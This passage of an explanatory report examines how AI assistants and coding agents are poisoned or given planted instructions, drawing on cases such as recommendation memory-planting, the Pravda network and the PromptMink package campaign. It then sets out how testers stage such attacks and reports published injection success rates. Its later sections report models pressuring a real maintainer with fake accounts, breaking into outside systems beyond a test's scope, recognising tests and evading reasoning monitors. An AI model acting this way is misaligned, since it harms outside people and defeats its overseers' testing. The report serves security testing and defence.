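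These companies were legitimate businesses using the method for promotion, so this is manipulation in actual use, not a demonstration. There is also little doubt about their aim, because it is written in the prompts. An operator could not rely on a model that gives users' messages priority over documents to prevent this, because the planted instruction arrives in a message that appears to come from the user.

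Microsoft's evidence about the effects is much weaker. It counted attempts to plant a memory, but a planted memory has an effect only if it is saved, recalled and acted on. Microsoft illustrates the method with a fictional website that ends up in an assistant's stored memories, but doesn't report how many people clicked the real links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. Its account of a finance chief who spends millions on a supplier because of a planted memory is hypothetical. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in Copilot.

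The count doesn't show how common planted prompts are on the open web either. Microsoft looked at links that people had emailed, so it would have missed a button on a page that nobody shared by email, and the true number of companies is probably higher than 31. Microsoft also doesn't say how many links it reviewed, so readers can't calculate what share contained such prompts.

*Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, refers to more than 50 companies. Its summary, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, seems to have confused the number of prompts with the number of companies.

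### The Pravda network and its effect on chatbots

Companies that plant recommendations write to one user's assistant at a time, while a propagandist can publish false articles and wait for chatbots to find them. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network had 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. Its report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also cited an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

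Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing so much for so few readers makes more sense if the material is meant for search engines and language models, a practice some researchers call "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that 33% of the answers repeated the false claims. Al Jazeera's opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* objects that NewsGuard didn't release its prompts, so nobody could repeat the test. It adds that two-thirds of the prompts presented falsehoods as facts or tried to elicit them, and that NewsGuard counted some answers as disinformation even though they warned that a claim was unverified.

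The mix of prompts could greatly affect the average. Suppose, hypothetically, that chatbots repeated a false claim in 10% of answers to neutral questions and 45% of answers to leading ones. With two leading prompts for every neutral one, the average would be 33%, which would overstate the risk to someone who asks a neutral question. Even a neutral question about one of the 15 stories would be unusual, since most people ask chatbots about other things.

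An author writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's false stories on ChatGPT and Copilot in November 2025. One claimed that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and the other that President Zelenskyy had banned Trump's social network. Both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. The author calls this test anecdotal, and the chatbots may have changed since March.

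Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. The chatbots occasionally referred to Kremlin-linked sites, but the researchers found little evidence that grooming was the reason. They attribute the references to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

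Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots from false stories that happen to reach them as they spread, and it classes the Pravda network as a deliberate attempt. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the data-void explanation, because Lawfare describes the network's purpose, while Alyukov and colleagues explain why chatbots sometimes cite it. The network could be trying to influence chatbots everywhere but succeeding only where it has little competition.

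A false article about a widely reported event has to outrank many accurate ones, while a false article about an obscure village may be the only close match to a search. This would fit the laboratory results when researchers added more correct documents to a collection. A chatbot that links to an article from the Pravda network has probably found it through a search, so the link is poor evidence that the network's articles have affected the model's training.

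A stronger test would compare how often chatbots repeat false stories from the same network on subjects with many reliable articles and on subjects with few. If the rates were equal, a lack of reliable sources could not be the main explanation. The two audits are too small to answer the question for chatbots in general, since one used only 15 stories and the other only 13 prompts. They also didn't measure whether the answers changed what users believed.

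### PromptMink and the choice of a dependency

Criminals have also published packages that coding agents then used. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly aimed at cryptocurrency developers. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. It cites similarities to the group's earlier work, such as its choice of targets, its hosting and its willingness to work on a single package for months.

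The attackers put the bait and the malware in separate packages. The bait package offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. It depended on many other packages, most of them popular and legitimate, but one stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published a replacement the same day and changed the bait package to use it. The bait could therefore keep building a reputation while the attackers replaced the malware. A person or model that read only the bait's code and documentation would have found nothing obviously malicious.

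Pezo gives two examples of AI agents using the same bait package. In January 2026, a bot called Zora posted on Moltbook, a website where AI agents discuss their work, that it had created a cryptocurrency. It said the package had a function it needed. On 28 February, a code change credited partly to Anthropic's Claude Opus added the package to an automated trading program, which its developers had apparently built for a programming contest.

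The credit to Claude shows that it took part in the change but not that it chose the package, since the developer may have asked for that package by name. A record of the conversation would show who chose it, but Pezo cites only the change. Zora's comment is more direct evidence that a model made the choice, although a model's later explanation of its choice isn't always accurate.

The title also simplifies what Claude did. Pezo writes in the introduction that the code change added the malicious package, but the detailed account shows that the change added the bait, which then brought in the malicious package. If Claude did choose the bait, it did not choose the malicious package directly.

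According to Pezo, the trading program ran the malicious code, which gave the attackers access to users' cryptocurrency wallets. Of these cases, this is the closest to confirmed harm through a model's choice, but the evidence doesn't establish that a model chose the package, and Pezo doesn't report that anyone lost money.

It is also uncertain whether the attackers aimed the documentation at coding agents. Pezo infers that agents "might have been" the real targets from the large number of packages and from documentation that boasts about how well they work. Human developers read such documentation too, and the attackers used language models to write much of their material, which could explain some of the promotional style. Pezo also writes that the group's packages have fooled coding agents more successfully than people, but two examples without a count of human victims can't support that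 comparison.

Pezo points out that attackers can test documentation on a coding model before they publish it, which they can't easily do with human victims. MITRE calls this step Verify Attack, and the account contains no evidence that this group took it.

PromptMink isn't slopsquatting, because it doesn't depend on a model inventing a package name. Checking that the package existed would not have caught it. The defender would have needed to examine everything the package installed, including indirect dependencies.

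### The npm packages of August 2026

In early August 2026, an attacker published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within about 48 hours, disguising them as ordinary software components. When a developer's program loaded one, the package downloaded further malware suited to the computer's operating system. The attacker spread the packages across many disposable accounts, so npm couldn't remove them all by closing one account.

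OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* lists 788 packages, Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 components. The three companies broadly agree on the campaign's size and on what the malware did.

The claim that the attacker exploited hallucinations is much less certain. OpenSourceMalware presents it as fact in its title, but says in the text only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. Paul McCarty, one of its researchers, used the same cautious wording in comments published by The Hacker News (2026). Some coverage omitted this caution. For example, Loupia's (2026) French headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, states that nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations.

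Sonatype describes an automated process that combined recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), with other words. Its account doesn't mention hallucination, and a program could generate hundreds of names this way without a language model.

The names may also point to dependency confusion, a different attack in which a criminal publishes a package under the name of a company's private one, often with a high version number, so that the company's software downloads the public copy by mistake. Many of the August packages had version numbers beginning with 35, and some names suggest the internal components of a payments company. OpenSourceMalware also found the addresses of Russian financial companies in the malware. This evidence is circumstantial too, but dependency confusion explains it at least as well as hallucination does.

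Researchers could test the hallucination theory by asking several models for suitable packages and comparing the invented names with the attacker's. They would also need a control group of similar names that the attacker didn't use, because a model and an attacker can independently arrive at the same name by combining obvious words. If the models invented the attacker's names far more often than the control names, the theory would be much more convincing. That still would not show that a model had led anyone to install one of the attacker's packages.

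None of the three companies identifies a victim whose model recommended one of these packages. The malware was real, but a model's role is inferred from the package names, as it is from the domain names in Unit 42's cases of web fraud. A model's role is also uncertain in PhantomRaven, an earlier npm campaign. Daily Security Review's *PhantomRaven Campaign Exploits AI Package Suggestions to Get into Developer Systems* attributes 126 packages and more than 86,000 downloads to the campaign, but many of the packages imitated real tools from GitLab and Apache, and people can mistake those names without a model's help.

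### Denominators, failures and motives

PhantomRaven's packages averaged about 680 downloads each. If each package received the 60 to 100 automated downloads that Eriksen describes as normal on the first day, these would account for 9% to 15% of the total. The rest could include repeated downloads by the same computers and later scans as well as new victims. A download total is therefore an unreliable estimate of how many people an attack reached, and it doesn't show how many of them were following a model's advice.

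Calculating the risk also requires knowing how many times the attack could have happened but didn't. Suppose coding agents added ten million packages to projects in the month when Claude helped to add the PromptMink bait. One bad choice would be a very small fraction of that total. If agents had added only a thousand cryptocurrency packages that month, the same case would suggest a much higher risk within that field. No case report includes the real totals.

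Failed attempts are missing from public reports for similar reasons. A researcher who tries an attack 50 times may publish the one attempt that worked, and a criminal has no reason to publish anything. Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. Someone who receives a false answer with a convincing citation may never learn that it was false, and an investigator who finds a malicious package may not have the conversation in which a model recommended it. Public reports could therefore make these attacks look more reliable than they are while understating how many people they affect.

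Intent is hard to establish from a package alone, because researchers register misleading names too. On its online show, OpenSourceMalware estimates that bug-bounty researchers, who look for security flaws for rewards, were responsible for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages entering OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, between October 2024 and January 2025. A count of suspicious packages can therefore include many that nobody meant to use for crime. Investigators can look for stolen data, control servers and links to earlier attacks, as ReversingLabs did with PromptMink, but such evidence usually shows intent to steal more clearly than intent to exploit a language model.

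Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products, and alarming findings help to sell them. After describing PromptMink, ReversingLabs recommends connecting coding agents to its own package database. Eriksen's report appears beside advertisements for Aikido's scanner, and Microsoft's report includes search instructions for Defender customers. But these companies have data that outsiders lack, so ignoring their reports would discard most of the available evidence. The details in the reports are often more cautious than the headlines. Microsoft acknowledges that the planted prompts didn't work consistently, and Eriksen acknowledges that the registered package harmed nobody.

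## How testers stage the same inputs

Security testers plant text in a system to see whether an attack works, much as an attacker does when rehearsing. One success may satisfy an attacker at the step MITRE calls Verify Attack, but a tester also needs to know how often the planted text works, where it fails, and whether the system would have made the same mistake without it. This requires a baseline, controls and repeated trials.

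### The procedure

The tester starts by stating what the attacker can reach. Ward and Harguess do this for a company's document assistant by drawing its components and marking where hostile text could enter, such as the document upload pipeline, the search index and the chat interface. An outsider who can only email a shared inbox calls for a different test from an employee who can edit the company wiki.

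The tester runs a set of questions on the clean system and records its answers, the documents it retrieves and any actions it takes. The tester then adds one planted document, memory or false premise and runs the same questions again. The model version, settings and instructions have to stay the same, or a change in the answers could have another cause.

Each trial should begin from a fresh copy of the system. Otherwise an agent with persistent memory might save the planted claim in the first trial and repeat it in the next nineteen, and the tester would count one success twenty times.

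A test of planted memory needs at least two sessions. In the first, the agent reads a page containing a false claim, and the tester checks whether it saved the claim. In the second, the tester gives the agent a related task and checks whether it recalls the claim and acts on it. A false premise doesn't need to be stored in memory, so the tester can ask the same question with and without the false detail and compare the answers. A third version of the question, with a true but unfamiliar detail, serves as a control.

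### A worked example

Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions from 4,000 help-desk articles and can ask a porter to fetch equipment. The spare headsets are in a cupboard labelled Cedar. A tester wants to know what would happen if someone with permission to edit articles added a false one, so they write one saying the headsets are in a cupboard labelled Juniper.

Juniper is the marker, a harmless false fact that the tester can recognise in the output. A good marker is one the model is unlikely to guess. The tester first searches the collection to make sure the word doesn't already appear there. The test runs on a separate copy of the assistant, where the porter function records each request without sending it.

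The tester writes 20 versions of the question and asks each one once in every condition. With no document added, the assistant answers Cedar 19 times and says once that it doesn't know. The tester then tries the planted article and two controls of the same length. One control, about cleaning headsets, is close enough in subject for the retriever to select it but irrelevant to where the spares are kept. The other is true and mentions that Cedar is beside the goods lift, a detail found in no other article.

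| Document added | Not retrieved | Retrieved and ignored | Flagged to the user | Repeated as fact | Porter sent to Juniper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Planted (Juniper) | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Irrelevant (cleaning) | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True (goods lift) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The middle four columns classify what the assistant told the user about the added document's content. An answer counts as flagged if it points out that the articles disagree. A program that searched for "Juniper" would count those two answers as successes for the attacker, so a person should read at least a sample of the output.

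The planted article succeeded in 5 of 20 trials (25%), or 36% of the 14 trials in which the retriever selected it. The other six trials provide little evidence about the assistant's judgement, because a better-written article might have been retrieved every time. The two flagged answers are more encouraging, since the user learned that something was wrong.

The irrelevant article didn't change the number of correct answers, so the five errors came from the planted article's claims, not from having an extra document. The test with the true article shows that the assistant uses new information, so the tester can repeat that test after adding a filter to check that genuine updates still get through.

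The last column records where the assistant sent the porter. In three of the five trials where it told the user Juniper, it also sent the porter there. In another trial, it told the user Cedar but put Juniper in the porter's instructions. The planted article therefore affected 6 of the 20 trials, and a tester who read only the answers would have missed one of them.

Results from a harmless marker may not hold for more sensitive information. The assistant might take more care over a supplier's bank details than over a cupboard, or the company's instructions might require it to. The tester could repeat the test in the isolated copy with an invented supplier and an account number that no bank has issued.

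### What 20 trials can show

The true success rate in the example could be well above or below 25%. A common way to show the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. With p at 0.25 and n at 20, the interval is centred at 0.29 and extends 0.18 either way, so the attack might work anywhere from about 11% to 47% of the time.

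Suppose the company installs a filter and the planted article then succeeds in 2 of 20 trials. The new interval is 3% to 30%, which overlaps heavily with the old one, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. With the same rates over 200 trials in each condition, the intervals would be 20% to 31% without the filter and 7% to 15% with it, and the tester could be fairly confident that the filter helped.

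A short test in which no attack succeeds is weak evidence that a system is safe. After 0 successes in 20 trials, the confidence interval for the attack's success rate still reaches 16%, and after 0 in 200 it reaches 2%.

The formula assumes the trials are independent. Asking one question 200 times gives a precise estimate for that question but doesn't show how the assistant would respond to other people's wording. Two hundred different wordings would be more informative, and using several planted articles would be better still, because a single article might be unusually convincing or poor.

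### When a model's answers and actions disagree

The porter's instructions are invented, but researchers have found a much more serious version. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running cybersecurity exercises on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

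In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the attack. In long tasks like this one, the software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

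With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With 16 edits, it still kept attacking in every run the testers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs (Wilson interval 4% to 30%). The rate is therefore very uncertain, but any rate in that range is worrying.

The added text in this experiment was true, but the model failed to act on it. As with planted falsehoods, the testers changed the context, used a common starting point, and measured what the model said separately from what it did. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do real harm. But the wording of the question mattered, and when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between words and actions was clear in just three models.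 A tester who relied on interviews would have had a much better opinion of these models than their actions justified.

### What the testing tools run

Several open-source tools automate different parts of this work. garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, includes probes for invented package names. It asks a model to write code for various tasks, extracts the packages that the code imports, and counts any name missing from a stored list of registered names as invented. The probes plant no false information, so they measure the model's ordinary mistakes. They have the usual weaknesses of registry checks, including false alarms over import names like those in Churilov's first count.

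PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit for building tests. The tester connects it to a system, supplies or generates prompts, and chooses a scorer, which can be a text search or another language model. To test for indirect prompt injection, PyRIT can place text in a file or web page, have the system process that file or page, and score the response.

promptfoo comes closer to the help-desk test. It can turn ordinary documents into poisoned ones that serve a stated goal. The tester loads these into a test collection, and promptfoo then puts questions to the system and grades the answers. It also has a test for agents with memory, which tries to plant a false memory and checks whether it affects a later answer. The tester still has to add controls such as the irrelevant and true articles.

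AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024, tests agents in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, in which the agent comes across planted instructions while working. It measures how often the agent completes its task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. It generally checks this by inspecting the simulated environment, for example to see whether a payment went through, so an agent that promised not to pay but paid anyway would fail.

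A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as developers train models to resist it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too close to perfect on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further progress. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to test and to improve its models, so a low failure rate against it may partly reflect practice against that particular attacker.

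### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access in its report AI 100-2. The 2025 edition covers indirect prompt injection and poisoning. The report helps testers with the first step of the procedure, stating what the attacker can do, but it isn't a set of test scripts.

The AI Testing Guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, describes tests for indirect prompt injection, hallucination and other weaknesses. OWASP's separate list of the top ten risks for agents includes memory and context poisoning (ASI06), in which an agent stores or retrieves false or malicious information that then influences its later decisions. The two-session memory test is useful here because a test that ends with the first conversation can't detect the problem.

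A company cannot determine an acceptable attack success rate from these documents, because it depends on the harm a successful attack would cause. A 5% chance of paying the wrong supplier would be intolerable, even though the same chance of sending a porter to the wrong cupboard is only a nuisance.

### What developers report about planted instructions

Developers publish some of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the version called Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

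OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, down from 3.77% in the earlier results. This is a real improvement only if OpenAI used equally difficult attacks both times. In both sets of results, planted instructions succeeded far more often than a user's own attempts.

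At a failure rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist a similar one. But an attacker who learns from each failed attempt could do better than this estimate. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

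The number of attempts matters just as much in Anthropic's results. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests with 200 attempts per scenario, in which adaptive attacks on Fable 5 as a coding agent had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. If 0.41% were the chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed 56% of the time, but if it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model would be very hard to attack. Readers need to know which of these a percentage measures before comparing it with another company's.

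Persistent attackers got past the defences of the older Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's card. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Models seem to be getting more resistant, at least to the kinds of attack that developers test.

These percentages all concern planted instructions, so a company that wants to know how its assistant handles planted falsehoods, such as the Juniper article, will have to run its own test.

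### Models that recognise tests

A staged test is meant to predict what a model will do when nobody is testing it, but the prediction becomes unreliable if the model notices the test and behaves differently. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A model with simulation awareness recognises that its surroundings are artificial and may take harmful actions because it expects no consequences, so tests would overestimate the risk. A model with evaluation awareness, as they use the term, recognises that someone is testing its conduct and may behave better than usual, so tests would underestimate the risk.

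The researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the other six models. GPT-6 Astra also tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 32% of runs. Because it usually stated that the results were fake, it is hard to know how often it would attempt this on the real internet, so the researchers left it out of their replays of the July incident.

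Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

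Models appear to be recognizing tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better able to evade monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it. A tester who only searches the written reasoning for words like "test" would miss those cases.

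Anthropic tries to detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested by examining its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, on this measure, awareness of being tested influenced a substantial choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The article objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

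The missing estimate matters because the effect could be large. If a share s of the runs are test-aware, the measured failure rate is

measured rate = s × b + (1 − s) × a

where a is the failure rate in unaware runs and b is the rate in aware ones. Suppose a model repeats a planted falsehood in 10% of trials and recognises 43% of them as tests. If it never fails when it recognises a test, its rate in the other trials is 0.10 ÷ 0.57, or about 18%. If awareness makes no difference, the rate is 10% in both groups. The share of aware runs alone can't tell a tester which is true.

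The tester can compare failure rates in aware and unaware runs, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the easiest. A better comparison pairs trials that use the same planted text, one in a realistic setting and one in an obviously artificial one. If the results match, awareness probably has little effect.

Asking a model after a task what it thought the task was for can reveal more than reading its reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified one in 45% of its answers to an open-ended follow-up question. The question may itself prompt the suspicion, so the model may not have suspected a test during all of those runs.

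Very little of this evidence concerns planted falsehoods. A model that behaves well because it suspects its conduct is being tested might not suspect a test when asked about a headset cupboard. If it does suspect one, it might also be more careful about conflicting sources and flag more of them than it would in ordinary use. The cybersecurity results don't settle this, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about how far their findings apply to other tasks.

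### What makes a staged input look staged

The models' reasoning in the AISI tests gives some idea of what they notice. Opus 5 considered checking whether a site's security certificate was cryptographically valid, because it thought a simulator might have made up the successful result. Mythos 5 looked at usage limits, the statistics of well-known projects and whether software downloads came from the usual servers. In one run it concluded that the version of GitHub it was using was producing files on demand.

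Models also saw staging where there was none. In replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 suggested that the maintainer was a planted character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many real developers keep such files. It also treated regular automated visits to GitHub from inside the test network as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though ordinary software could produce the same traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument like these and found that every type the models used favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever would let it finish the task.

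They therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said that the situation was simulated. Mythos 5 had said much the same about a real person. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test should be interpreted more cautiously. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning to it that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

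In a document test, the likely giveaways are more ordinary. A planted article might have no author, a creation date of that morning, a file name containing "test" and a sentence that repeats the user's question exactly. The repeated question also made several filters look better than they were. The tester can avoid most of these problems by giving planted articles the format, length and history of real ones, and by using a copy of the company's actual collection instead of a dozen invented documents about a fictional company.

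### Testing without harming anyone

A realistic test must not expose other people to the attack. In the July incident, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

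Telling a model that it is offline is no substitute for disconnecting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the cases in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The fourth case turned up later. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

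Testers should therefore check the isolation themselves before the first run, for example by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) requires a test environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes later tests of GPT-6 Astra in which AISI used a language model to simulate the entire environment, so no action had any effect outside it.

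Full simulation is very safe, but GPT-6 Astra often recognised it. The help-desk test can avoid much of this conflict between safety and realism, because the tester can run the company's real retriever, model and articles on a machine whose only outside connection is to the model, and simulate only the porter function. An agent that has to browse the web or install software is harder to test this way, because the tester has to supply copies of the sites and registries it uses.

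The tester should plant text only in collections that the company owns or has permission to alter. A false statement on a public wiki or forum could mislead people outside the test, and other systems could copy it before the tester removes it. The tester should also leave employees' personal data out of the test copy unless the questions require it.

The planted text should also do no damage if it gets outside the test. For example, testers can plant an instruction to write a harmless word to a log. If the word appears there, the agent has followed the planted instruction. The researchers took a similar precaution with the skills in the HalluSquatting trials.

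A tester who finds a weakness in a supplier's product should report it privately and allow time for a fix before publishing details. Lists of invented package names need the same care. If a test reaches somebody else's system, the tester needs to tell the people affected, as Anthropic did after its four incidents.

Removing the planted article from the collection may not remove its effects. The search index can still hold its embedding, the software may have stored an answer based on it, and an agent may have saved the claim in its memory or in a summary of its work. A distinctive marker such as "Juniper" makes these copies easier to find. The tester can search every store for it, delete the matches, and rerun the original 20 questions to check that the assistant answers "Cedar" again.
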